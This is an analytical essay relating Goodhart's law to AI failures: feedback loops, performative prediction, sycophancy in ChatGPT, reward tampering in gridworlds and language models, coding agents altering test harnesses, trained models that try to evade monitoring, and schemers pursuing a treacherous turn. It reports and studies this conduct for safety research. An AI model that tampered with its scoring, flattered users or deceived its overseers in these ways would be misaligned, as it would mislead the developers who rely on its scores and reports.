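A small model shows when an early lead grows. Two equally good advertisements compete, and the leader has a share s of the clicks. Its odds are s/(1 − s), so a share of 55% means odds of 1.22. In each round, the algorithm makes the size of each advertisement proportional to its last share raised to the power k, and users click in proportion to size. The new odds are then the old odds raised to the power k, which is simpler to write with logarithms:

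log-odds in the next round = k × log-odds in this round

| Rounds | Leader's share, k = 1.5 | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 55% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 55% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 55% | 50.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% | 50.0% |

A small lead grows into a monopoly if the multiplier is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The lead can arise by chance alone. If two equally good advertisements appear at the same size, one or the other will get at least 55 of the first 100 clicks about 37% of the time.

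The loop harms users when the worse advertisement takes over, but not when the two are equally good. Suppose the trailing advertisement would attract 5% more clicks than the leader at the same size because it is more useful. With k = 1.5, the leader still ends up with 99.8% of the clicks after ten rounds, and the trailing advertisement would have to be about 11% better to overtake it. With k = 0.5, the better advertisement overtakes from any starting point and settles at 52.4% of the clicks. It would have had 51.2% at equal sizes, so the loop exaggerates its advantage but still ranks the two correctly.

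Real advertising systems can have a setting that resembles k. Bottou and colleagues tested a "squashing exponent", a power to which the system raises part of the estimated click probability before ranking the advertisements. An exponent below 1 reduces the influence of the estimates relative to the bids. It was meant to account for uncertainty in the estimates, but it should also weaken a feedback loop that runs through them.

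### Why the closest fit is causal

The goal G is the usefulness of the advertisements that people see, and the proxy M is the number of clicks. Noise can explain the initial 55% share, so the case may begin as regressional Goodhart. Noise cannot explain the later growth, because noise in a share normally shrinks as clicks accumulate. Extremal Goodhart describes the extreme final share of 99.9% better than it describes the process that leads there, because the display already distorts the clicks in the first round, when the leader has 57.5%.

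The sampling test suggests causal Goodhart. If every advertisement appeared at the same size and someone picked the one with the most clicks, clicks would indicate usefulness fairly well, apart from noise. The systematic gap between clicks and usefulness appears when the algorithm enlarges an advertisement, which raises M without making the advertisement more useful.

The feedback loop doesn't need a second agent, although one could exploit it. An advertiser could gain a lasting lead by paying people for a few clicks in the first round. That would be adversarial Goodhart, with causal Goodhart as the method.

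The closest published parallel to the advertisement example is Manheim and Garrabrant's example of windmills that change the wind their builders relied on. In both cases, acting on a measurement changes what is being measured. But if the builders measured the wind again, they would get lower readings and choose other sites, whereas the algorithm responds to new click counts by favouring the same advertisement even more.

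### Weak steps that add up

One could object that none of the four categories really fits, because each describes a single choice or intervention. The advertising failure grows over time, without strong optimisation at any step. Manheim and Garrabrant mention repeated selection in a footnote about evolution but set it aside as unnecessary for explaining the basic dynamics.

The objection about repetition has a fairly good answer. Bottou and colleagues represent the user loop by copying their causal diagram for each page and drawing arrows from one copy to the next, which turns the loop into a chain where causes always come before effects. If we treat the changes of type size the same way, each change is an intervention, and the definition of causal Goodhart applies to it.

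Each round optimises only weakly, but the process as a whole is a strong optimiser. Ten rounds with a multiplier of 1.5 increase the log-odds by a factor of 57.7, exactly as one round with a multiplier of 57.7 would. A designer who checked only the first round would see the leader gain 2.5 percentage points and might reasonably ignore it.

"Causal" is the right label for how the gap arises, but it leaves out the strength of the loop (the multiplier k), which a designer also needs to know. The sampling test gives the same result for k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 because the display affects the clicks in both cases. Yet the better advertisement always wins when k = 0.5 and can disappear when k = 1.5.

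### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory that includes the feedback loop from the start. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution D(θ) depends on θ, the settings of the model in use. Retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average error on data from D(θ), and the model with those settings then produces new data. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average error when each is measured on the data it produces.

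One of their examples works much like the advertising model. Take a group of people for whom some outcome has a 60% chance when predictions have no influence. The model predicts a chance of 0.5 + θ, and the prediction moves the actual chance to 0.6 + εθ. Retraining then follows the rule

θ in the next round = 0.1 + ε × θ in this round

If ε is 0.2 and θ starts at zero, it goes to 0.1, 0.12 and 0.124, and settles at 0.125. The stable model predicts 62.5%, and the prediction is accurate because it has changed the outcome. (The full example has a second group with the opposite tendency, which doesn't alter the calculation.)

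Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general condition. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the settings change, β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the error function. As with k, a product below 1 guarantees that differences between starting points shrink. If the product is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge.

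#### Stable but wrong

A model can be stable without giving the designer what they want. Once a worse advertisement has 99.9% of the clicks, a model trained on those clicks predicts that the advertisement will keep them, and it does, so checking the predictions against the clicks would reveal nothing wrong. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable models converge to the model with the highest error on its own data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find predictors that shape the data and whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and raises the question of whether such predictions are valuable.

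Performative optimality doesn't solve this problem either, because it is defined by prediction error. In the example above, the optimal model predicts 66.7% when the actual chance is 63.3%. Its error is still the lowest possible because predicting 66.7% makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict. By the same reasoning, the error in predicting clicks might be lowest under a monopoly, where clicks are very easy to predict. The theory describes how M and the data change together, but the designer still has to put G into the error function.

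Farina and Perdomo (2026) extend the guarantee of stability in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They prove that if a learning algorithm's average regret falls towards zero, choosing at random among the models it has produced is approximately stable, however the predictions affect the data. Regret is the difference between the algorithm's total error and that of the best single model in hindsight.

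Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods naturally prevent runaway feedback loops. They call a loop "runaway" when designers keep retraining because the model never fits the newest data. The advertising monopoly is a runaway loop in the sense used in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but it is stable by Farina and Perdomo's definition, so their theorem does not rule it out.

They also describe a real loop in which, as with the windmills, acting on a prediction makes it less accurate. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual likelihood of graduating jumps upwards for students below the cutoff. The prediction is less accurate for these students because the help works, so a poor fit between prediction and outcome can be good news.

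### Loops and poor proxies in language models

Repeatedly optimising a bad measure is a feedback loop in the sense used in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) only if a high score in one round helps to produce a high score in the next.

In-context reward hacking is a borderline case. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, studied models that see the effects of their earlier outputs while in use, without further training. In one example, a model tries to increase engagement with its Twitter posts. It reads its previous posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity.

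Each of the model's posts influences the next, which creates a feedback loop. Engagement would be a poor proxy even without this loop. If the model wrote a thousand posts at once and published the one likely to attract the most engagement, that post would probably be toxic too. The loop mainly helps the model find such posts. It would be more like the advertising case if controversial posts attracted followers who wanted more controversy, because past engagement would then increase engagement with later posts.

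The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 looks even more like a proxy problem. On 25 April, the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

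A change in weights can have this effect in a single round of training. Suppose a flattering answer loses 2 points on the main signal and gains 3 from user ratings. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, flattery lowers the overall score by half a point. If it has 50%, flattery raises the score by half a point, and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI also admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This could describe a loop in which flattered users come to expect flattery and rate it more highly. It could also mean that people's immediate ratings are a poor guide to what helps them later. The second reading is more likely to explain the failure, because the new version flattered users from the start and was in use for only a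 few days before OpenAI began withdrawing it.

The release process had a similar weakness. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company went ahead because users evaluated it favourably in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users. Users' immediate reactions had helped to train the model, so a test based on the same kind of reaction was unlikely to expose the problem.

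## Environmental embedding and tampering with the scoring device

A more capable agent than the advertising algorithm might change the click counter itself rather than only distort the counts. In standard accounts of reinforcement learning, reward comes from the environment, but Amodei and colleagues point out that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute it, even when the reward is an abstraction like the score in a board game. Because this device is in the same world as the agent, an agent playing a board game with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with the sensor that counts the score and award itself points "by fiat".

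*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* concludes that nobody can build a perfectly faithful version of an abstract objective, because certain sequences of actions physically replace the objective function. It calls this failure wireheading, though a plainer name is reward tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the term "wireheading" to experiments in the 1950s, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food.

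The scoring device can also be a person who supplies the reward, in which case the agent may get more reward by coercing or harming them. Amodei and colleagues find this case particularly concerning. The agent could also use gentler pressure. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". If that is true, and the algorithms are supposed to serve useful content, they already tamper with their reward.

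### Rocks and Diamonds

When Garrabrant published *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. He thought that most AI did not act in environments where it would be a problem. Two years later, Krakovna and Kumar proposed reward tampering as an example in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*. With G for the goal and M for the proxy, their diagram is

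G → M ← W

The goal, G, affects the proxy, M, and so does a third variable, W, which the agent can change. W might be the settings of the reward function, the human feedback that trains it, the settings of the agent's sensors or the status of an off switch. The agent can raise M by changing W instead of improving G, so this is a causal Goodhart failure.

Their example is Rocks and Diamonds, a gridworld in which the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In Everitt and colleagues' version, one number sets the reward for each diamond in the goal area and another sets the reward for each rock. Each number is either +1 or −1 and changes sign when the agent steps on a particular square. Both numbers start with the wrong sign, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both numbers.

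Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks. The table gives the reward per step once everything is in place.

| Behaviour | Reward received | Diamonds delivered | Diamonds minus rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, delivers the rocks | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Sets both numbers to +1, delivers everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both numbers to +1. Krakovna and Kumar take G to be the number of diamonds delivered, and by that measure the tampering does no harm. Everitt and colleagues also subtract the rocks, which makes tampering two points worse than working without tampering. On either definition, M rises from 1 to 3 and G does not rise. The sampling test also points to causal Goodhart, because among agents that visit the user and leave the numbers alone, those with the highest reward have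 delivered diamonds and left the rocks behind.

An agent that avoids the user keeps the reward function it started with, but Everitt and colleagues still count this as tampering because the designer relied on the agent meeting the user. Considered alone, the initial reward function is like the misplaced minus sign, and none of the four categories fits. But the designer's plan included the correction, and the agent cut the link between the user's wishes and the reward. If the proxy is the whole process, including the correction, causal Goodhart is the better label.

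### Does tampering change the proxy or the world?

One can object that none of the four Goodhart categories covers an agent that replaces its scoring device. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the proxy as a fixed function M(s), and their categories describe what goes wrong when someone pursues states where M(s) is high. On this view, an agent that rewires its score counter has replaced M with a different function.

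Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "the proxy" refers to. Suppose a board game offers 100 points and has a counter that can show any number up to 999.

| Behaviour | Points under the rules | Counter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 60 | 60 |
| Plays badly | 20 | 20 |
| Doesn't play, changes the counter | 0 | 999 |

If the proxy M is the function that the counter was built to compute, then M is the number of points under the rules, and the tampering agent gets the lowest possible score, 0. Points under the rules are still a good guide to skill. Nothing has optimised M, so under this definition the tampering is none of the four kinds of Goodhart failure.

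If M is the counter's reading, the tampering agent scores 999. The state s must then include the counter, and M(s) is the number the counter shows in s. Rewiring the counter changes s but not the function M. This is a causal Goodhart failure, specifically metric manipulation, like the teacher who changes grades.

Training responds to the reading, so the reading is the better choice here, as it was for the score in Q\*bert. But the objection identifies something the causal label leaves out. Everitt and colleagues note that a standard Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, gives no way to identify tampering with the reward function. In that description, flipping a number in Rocks and Diamonds is just another way to reach a high-reward state. To call it tampering, someone has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and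 under what conditions the designer trusts it.

*Embedded Agency* doesn't settle which kind of Goodhart failure tampering is. It suggests that tampering could be extremal, because typical actions leave the source of reward alone while the highest-scoring ones tend to capture it. It also allows that tampering could be causal, "or a fifth, or something all its own". The extremal reading fits an agent that sets the counter to 999 in a game with 100 points, but not one that sets it to 60, which is an ordinary score even though the agent has tampered just as much.

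#### Agents that judge plans by the current function

The two meanings of "the proxy" also correspond to two ways of building an agent. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to get high future readings, so it rates a plan to seize the counter highly. *Embedded Agency* describes Daniel Dewey's alternative, in which the agent uses its current reward function to score the outcomes it expects from its plans. A plan to hack the function then scores poorly, because its expected outcome leaves the task undone.

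For this second kind of agent, M is the function, not the reading. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent can still go wrong in Rocks and Diamonds, where the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent takes into account that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it avoids both the user and the special squares, and gathers rocks. This keeps the mistaken function in place, even though the agent isn't trying to raise the reading. If the agent plans as though its current function will govern all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds once the user has corrected the function.

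A replaced goal is harder to classify than a replaced proxy. *Embedded Agency* imagines a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that is supposed to satisfy human preferences could give people this drug to make its job easier. M and G would then agree almost perfectly, because people would want what they were getting. The failure is visible only if G is defined as what people wanted before they took the drug. Under that definition, the case is causal Goodhart, because the agent has changed the preferences that determine its score.

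### The border with closed eyes

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering according to what the agent interferes with. In reward function tampering, the agent improperly influences the program that computes the reward, that program's output or the feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program intact but feeds it misleading information about the world. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination and stops driving.

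The robot that closes its eyes is a case of input tampering, because its reward program still counts the visible messes correctly. It is a borderline case, though, because Everitt and colleagues allow for some variation in how the input relates to the world. If an agent and its reward program share a camera, turning the agent's head changes the input to both, as a designer would expect. The agent tampers only when it pushes the relationship beyond the range the designer intended. Keeping both eyes shut for a whole shift is outside that range, though blinking is presumably within it. Because the border depends on the designer's intentions, two robots could make the same movement but only one would be tampering.

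Everitt and colleagues define the relationship in terms of the features that matter for the task. Otherwise a picture in front of the lens would not count as tampering, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. They illustrate this with another version of Rocks and Diamonds, in which the agent sees only four squares at a time. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. The agent can visit a special square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens. It earns the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fakes and then going to look at the goal area.

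An agent can exploit a reward program without altering the program or its input. If the program gives too much reward in some state, perhaps because of an accidental bug, the agent can go to that state. Everitt and colleagues class this as gaming rather than tampering.

Tampering with the board-game sensor in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could target either the reward function or its inputs. An agent that puts a fake piece in front of the sensor tampers with the input, while one that edits the stored count tampers with the function or its output. The fake piece is an intermediary intervention and the edited count is metric manipulation, both of which are forms of causal Goodhart. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" places a robot closing its eyes under partially observed goals and the edited count under environmental embedding, so causal Goodhart includes cases from two of the paper's six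 sources.

### The delusion box

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called for more realistic experiments with a "delusion box". Ring and Orseau (2011) introduced the box in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* as a hypothetical device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. With every action, the agent can also give the box a program that converts the world's output into what the agent perceives. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

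Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. The agents have unlimited computing power and differ only in what they value.

- The reinforcement learning agent values reward, which arrives as part of what it perceives. It programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent values reaching a goal quickly. Since its goal is defined by what it perceives, it fakes the shortest series of perceptions that counts as success.
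- The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions of its own inputs, so it makes those inputs easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent values ruling out possible worlds. Constant use of the box would hide the world it is trying to learn about, so it avoids this.

The argument about the reinforcement learning agent can be made exact. Let p be the probability it assigns to having a box, and r its average reward if it has one but doesn't use it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth more than p. Not using it is worth less than p × r + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would give perfect reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

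p > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns a reward of 0.5, the agent needs at most two-thirds confidence that the box exists before it cheats. If honest work earns 0.9, it needs at most about 91%. A higher reward for honest work delays the cheating, but prevents it only if the reward is perfect.

The delusion box is what Everitt and colleagues call input tampering, and it is causal Goodhart for the same reason as a robot shutting its eyes. But the reinforcement learning agent can fake the reward and keep the rest of its view accurate, while the robot also loses sight of the office. Everitt and colleagues observe that this loss discourages tampering when an agent and its reward function share the same observations, because the agent may need the information. Giving the reward function its own camera removes this deterrent.

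Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's own code. In a simple special case, the best reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its code. The agent already gets the maximum reward, so it can only lose the ability to keep collecting it. They present their results more as arguments than as formal proofs, and no real system closely resembles these agents. Still, the results show that the incentive to tamper comes from valuing a signal, even when the reward program isn't faulty.

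### Language models that control their own grades

Africa and Ting tested a simple form of tampering by letting language models set their own reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. In the self-grading condition, the model graded its own answers from 0 to 1, and the grade became its reward. In the "honest" condition, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In the control condition, it gave no grades.

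On summaries, the self-grading Llama model reached a reward of about 0.95 with an accuracy of about 0.05, while both figures were about 0.20 in the control group. Accuracy here is ROUGE, an automatic comparison with a reference summary, so it is also a proxy. The grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the self-grading condition and 0.55 in the honest one. More than half of the inflation was therefore overconfidence that appeared without any incentive, and control over the reward added the remaining 0.37.

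Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the best policy under three assumptions: an action that gives the maximum reward is always available, honest work earns at most some lower amount, and future rewards count for less than present ones. Each honest step then gives up at least the difference between the two amounts, which is 0.2 if the maximum is 1 and honest work earns at most 0.8. The proof doesn't establish how fast training will find the best policy. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

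In arithmetic, the failure is causal Goodhart. Models in the honest condition inflated their arithmetic grades little or not at all, so the grades were about right on average until they controlled the reward. "None" is a more plausible label for summaries, since the grades were a poor guide even when nothing depended on them.

#### Coding agents and their tests

Coding agents often work in the same file system as the program that scores them. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do machine learning engineering, treats the scoring code as part of the workspace the agent can change, and measures tampering with it as a separate outcome. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which agents disabled checks, leaked the correct labels or falsified measurements. The oldest is a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, and the others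 are from 2026.

When agents rewrite their own supporting code, later versions inherit any change to the scoring. If each round of improvement has a 2% chance of leaving an altered scorer in place, the chance of this happening at least once in ten rounds is about 18%. The fixed-proxy objection matters most in practice here. A later version may do nothing wrong and still optimize for a bad score, and someone who looked only at that version's behaviour would not find the cause.

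In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in its production training then behaved badly in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models earned reward when their solutions to programming problems passed the tests, but the researchers left three loopholes. A model could make any answer count as equal to the right one, end the program before the tests ran, or change the reported result to a pass. Only the last clearly changes the output of the reward function. Making wrong answers look equal to right ones is closer to input tampering, since the tests still run as written.

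The models learned about the hacks either from the prompt or from earlier training. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them, all four models still learned to use them under most training settings. In the other version, Golechha and colleagues first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the hacks. Both Olmo models then learned to use them, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

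The wider misbehaviour was less consistent than Anthropic reported. The table shows one of the more misaligned runs from each version. The overall score averages six tests, of which "framing a colleague" contributed most.

| Run | Overall misalignment | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B, hacks described in the prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, trained on documents | 12.8% | 65% |

Without the colleague test, the average for the Olmo 7B run falls from 12.8% to about 2.4%. Training on the documents also raised two models' misalignment scores before they had cheated at all, a result Anthropic had not seen, so some of the effect may come from reading about hacks rather than carrying them out. Framing a colleague earned these models no reward during training, so while it may be a consequence of reward hacking, it is not itself a gap between M and G that optimisation created.

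#### From loopholes to seeking reward

A model can exploit a loophole out of habit, without any general interest in its reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that interest directly. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style while the developer or user prefers another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies use the first style shows how far the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's or user's.

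This gap tended to grow over a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, the gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. The tests didn't require any of these models to tamper, but a model that follows its grader against its developer's wishes has a reason to tamper if it gets the chance.

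In a 2026 experiment, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Anthropic took 80 production environments it knew were hackable and trained a model the size of its Opus models on them. In simulated tests, the model tampered with its reward, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade safety monitoring. Anthropic found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond the current task.

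Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary training would produce such a model. It is stronger evidence about how the sources on the 2016 list are connected. The model learned to cheat in environments with exploitable flaws, then tried to tamper with the reward itself in tests where it had access to it. A designer who dismisses ordinary loopholes as minor may therefore be training a model to tamper with its scoring device when it can.

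## Whether the trained system counts as an adversary

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for using bleach, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. We can describe the robot as a tool, with the designer as the only agent, or as a second agent that the designer rewards, like an employee on a bonus. Manheim and Garrabrant include failures of agents rewarded by someone else under adversarial Goodhart and call them cobra effects.

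### Cobra effects and Campbell's law

The name comes from a story about colonial India that may not be true. British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras in order to kill them and collect it. India ended up with more cobras than before. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula, the incentive adds the regulator's measure M to whatever the agent already wanted:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M

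Suppose a villager can kill three cobras a day by hunting or five by breeding them, and the effort of a day of either offsets the value of two rewards. Without a reward, the villager does neither. With one reward per dead cobra, hunting yields a net gain of one reward a day and breeding yields three. The authorities had overlooked breeding as a cause of dead cobras.

This is a "normal" cobra effect, in which the agent raises M by changing what causes it. In a "non-causal" cobra effect, the agent's pursuit of M leads to extremal Goodhart or worsens regressional Goodhart.

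Campbell's law doesn't require an incentive. It holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with their model of an agent that acts before the regulator selects. Manheim gives the example of Enron, an energy company that legally manipulated electricity prices. Some electricity markets set prices by a known optimisation method, so a power plant's owner can schedule maintenance to move prices in their favour. Enron's desire for profit didn't come from the market's designers.

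### All six sources or none

Reinforcement learning closely fits the description of a cobra effect, since the designer sets an incentive and the agent optimises for it. An untrained network has essentially no earlier goal, so its new goal is the metric M. If having this goal makes the network a second agent, all six sources on the 2016 list can produce adversarial Goodhart.

| Source | What the designer rewards | What the agent does | Cobra effect |
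|---|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | Few visible messes | Closes its eyes | Normal |
| Complicated systems | Points in Q\*bert | Triggers the scoring bug | Non-causal |
| Abstract rewards | A reward model's score | Writes text unlike any the model has judged | Non-causal |
| Goodhart's law | Bleach use | Pours bleach away | Normal |
| Feedback loops | Clicks | Enlarges popular advertisements | Normal |
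| Environmental embedding | A counter's reading | Changes the counter | Normal |

Feedback loops fit the adversarial label least well. A fixed rule that sets an ad's type size by its popularity isn't pursuing clicks, so the label applies only if an algorithm chooses sizes to get more clicks. The last column also adds little, because it repeats the split between causal failures, which it marks "normal", and extremal ones, which it marks "non-causal".

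If an adversary must instead have a goal that didn't come from the designer's reward, as Enron did, none of the six sources is adversarial, because the list includes no such party. Under environmental embedding, a person may supply the reward, but that person appears only as someone the agent might coerce. The adversarial examples under abstract rewards don't need an attacker.

#### Who is the regulator?

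The same action can fall into a different category depending on who the regulator is. Manheim and Garrabrant note that changing grades is an example of causal Goodhart only if the teacher who changes them is the regulator. If a ministry pays teachers according to their pupils' grades, the ministry is the regulator and the same action is a cobra effect.

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* puts the AI in the regulator's role and treats causal Goodhart as a mistake of understanding, as when a regulator removes birds because they eat crops, without considering that they also eat pests. In the bleach robot case, the designer made the mistake by trusting bleach use, and the robot acts on it without being mistaken about M itself. Treating the designer and the robot as a single regulator obscures that the designer has the goal G while the robot chooses the actions.

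Manheim's paper on multi-agent failures supports treating the trained system and its designer as one agent. Its examples of single-agent failures include programs that returned an empty list as a sorted one or deleted the file containing the target output. It uses "goal co-option" only for an opponent that interferes with the system a victim runs or relies on, for example by changing the victim's reward function. It describes cobra effects only as something that can cause or amplify other failures.

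### Evidence from the original authors

Amodei and colleagues described an "adversarial relationship" between a learning system and its reward function to introduce a remedy. A reward function is usually static, so it cannot respond when a system searches it for flaws. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that would look for situations the system rates highly but a person would rate poorly. The phrase "adversarial relationship" refers to the system's search for flaws and doesn't imply that the system has any goal besides reward.

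Garrabrant's example is stronger evidence, because he proposed the adversarial category and applied it to an AI. In a "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is too weak to take over, then pursues its own ends once it is strong enough. The designer's goal is for the AI to behave well forever, and the proxy is good behaviour in training, when the AI lacks power. The AI's own goal is whatever it wants to do with the universe.

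Garrabrant classed many cases of overfitting, where a learning algorithm fits its training data too closely, as extremal Goodhart, so he didn't treat every trained system as an adversary. An algorithm can overfit without having a goal of its own, unlike the AI in the treacherous turn, which has a goal that good behaviour in training helps it reach.

In a later comment on *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna wrote that she had first grouped adversarial effects with failures such as tampering, where behaviour departs from the stated objective, but changed her mind. She and Kumar concluded that an adversary can exploit any gap. If so, we can't tell whether there is an adversary just by finding a gap, and we also need evidence about what the system is pursuing.

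### Systems that use reward to get something else

A middle position is that a trained system is an adversary only if it pursues something other than reward and uses reward to get it. This includes a system that takes a treacherous turn but not a robot that simply pursues bleach use.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* provides a way to test this position. It asks which motivations would lead an AI to behave in ways that training reinforces, and describes three kinds that could do equally well in a simplified model:

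- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something closely tied to being selected by training.
- A schemer wants a later consequence of being selected, such as the power to make paperclips long after deployment.
- A "kludge" has several narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing a reward model, which together produce high reward.

Under the middle position, a schemer is an adversary, but a fitness-seeker that wants only reward is not. A kludge of motives is not necessarily an adversary either, though some combinations could include a hidden long-term aim. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes a similar distinction, describing a classic schemer as an "intelligent adversary" and fitness-seekers as safer in many ways. It also finds that current misalignment is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

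An influence-seeker is a kind of fitness-seeker that is harder to classify. It wants to keep its influence over the AI's behaviour, and gets reward as a means to that end. Developers could distinguish it from a reward-seeker by credibly offering high reward for harmful behaviour. The reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to remove the tendency, while the influence-seeker would refuse in order to avoid detection. The influence-seeker is an adversary under the middle position, although *The behavioral selection model* groups it with reward-seekers.

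Krakovna and Kumar discuss learned optimisers, which are trained systems that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own. They match "instrumental alignment" with causal Goodhart and "deceptive alignment" with adversarial Goodhart. For example, a robot that wants a full dustbin may clean floors to collect the dust. Cleaning serves the robot's own goal, but the robot isn't exploiting the designer's use of M. It would be if it cleaned only so that the designer would keep it running until it could do something else. The definition of an adversary therefore also needs to be more precise, and should cover only systems that seek a high score because of what the designer will do in response.

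#### When motives are hard to observe

A schemer and a reward-seeker can behave identically throughout training, so whether a system counts as an adversary may depend on something nobody can observe. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the claim that an AI is scheming has several parts, including that its goals diverge from people's and that it tends to pursue them autonomously. A robot that closes its eyes has shown neither, since it may only be responding to reward.

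Motives can also change during training. A schemer that only needs to earn reward in training might lose its original aim and become a reward-seeker. Conversely, *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward that doesn't favour scheming can still amplify it in a model with certain traits.

Despite these difficulties, the middle position fits Garrabrant's examples best. On this view, none of the six sources is adversarial in itself, though an adversary could exploit any of them. A robot might close its eyes only because that earns reward, or it might do so to get its owner to stop checking on it. The first case is causal Goodhart, and the second is adversarial Goodhart carried out through causal Goodhart.

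### Is the category too broad?

A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the "adversarial" category in Garrabrant's taxonomy was too broad to be very useful. The critic later accepted that mixing statistical and agent-based definitions was probably the best one could realistically do, and agreed that the category was worth having, but still wanted to subdivide it.

One of the critic's examples is an agent learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode, and the designer forgot to penalise it. Penalties were common and rewards hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once and score zero. The critic discusses this as a way a delegated agent's incentives can go wrong, which treats training as an incentive, as in a cobra effect. Much of the category's breadth comes from treating training this way. The navigation agent would not belong in the category under the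 narrower definition of an adversary.

Manheim replied that multi-agent failures are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. In one of his models, an adversary makes a regressional failure worse through noise alone. The victim wants a high value of x but sees only a noisy measurement of it, while the adversary wants x to be low and can favour cases with more noise. Suppose the victim picks the highest score from 100 candidates whose true values have variance 1. If the noise also has variance 1, the winner scores about 3.5 on average and has a true value of about 1.8. If the adversary raises the noise variance to 9, the winner scores about 7.9 but has a true value of only 0.8.

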